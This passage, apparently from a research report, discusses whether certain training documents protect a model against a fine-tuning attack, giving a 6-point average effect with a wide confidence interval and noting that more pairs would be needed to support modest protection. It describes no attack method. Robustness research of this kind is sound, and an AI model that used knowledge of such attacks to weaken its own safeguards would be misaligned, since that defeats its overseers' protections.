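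In the strongest test, the average difference is 6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 15. The documents may slow a short attack at a low learning rate, but the experiment doesn't show that they help against a stronger one. Six pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to one from 2 to 10 points, which would support a claim of modest protection.
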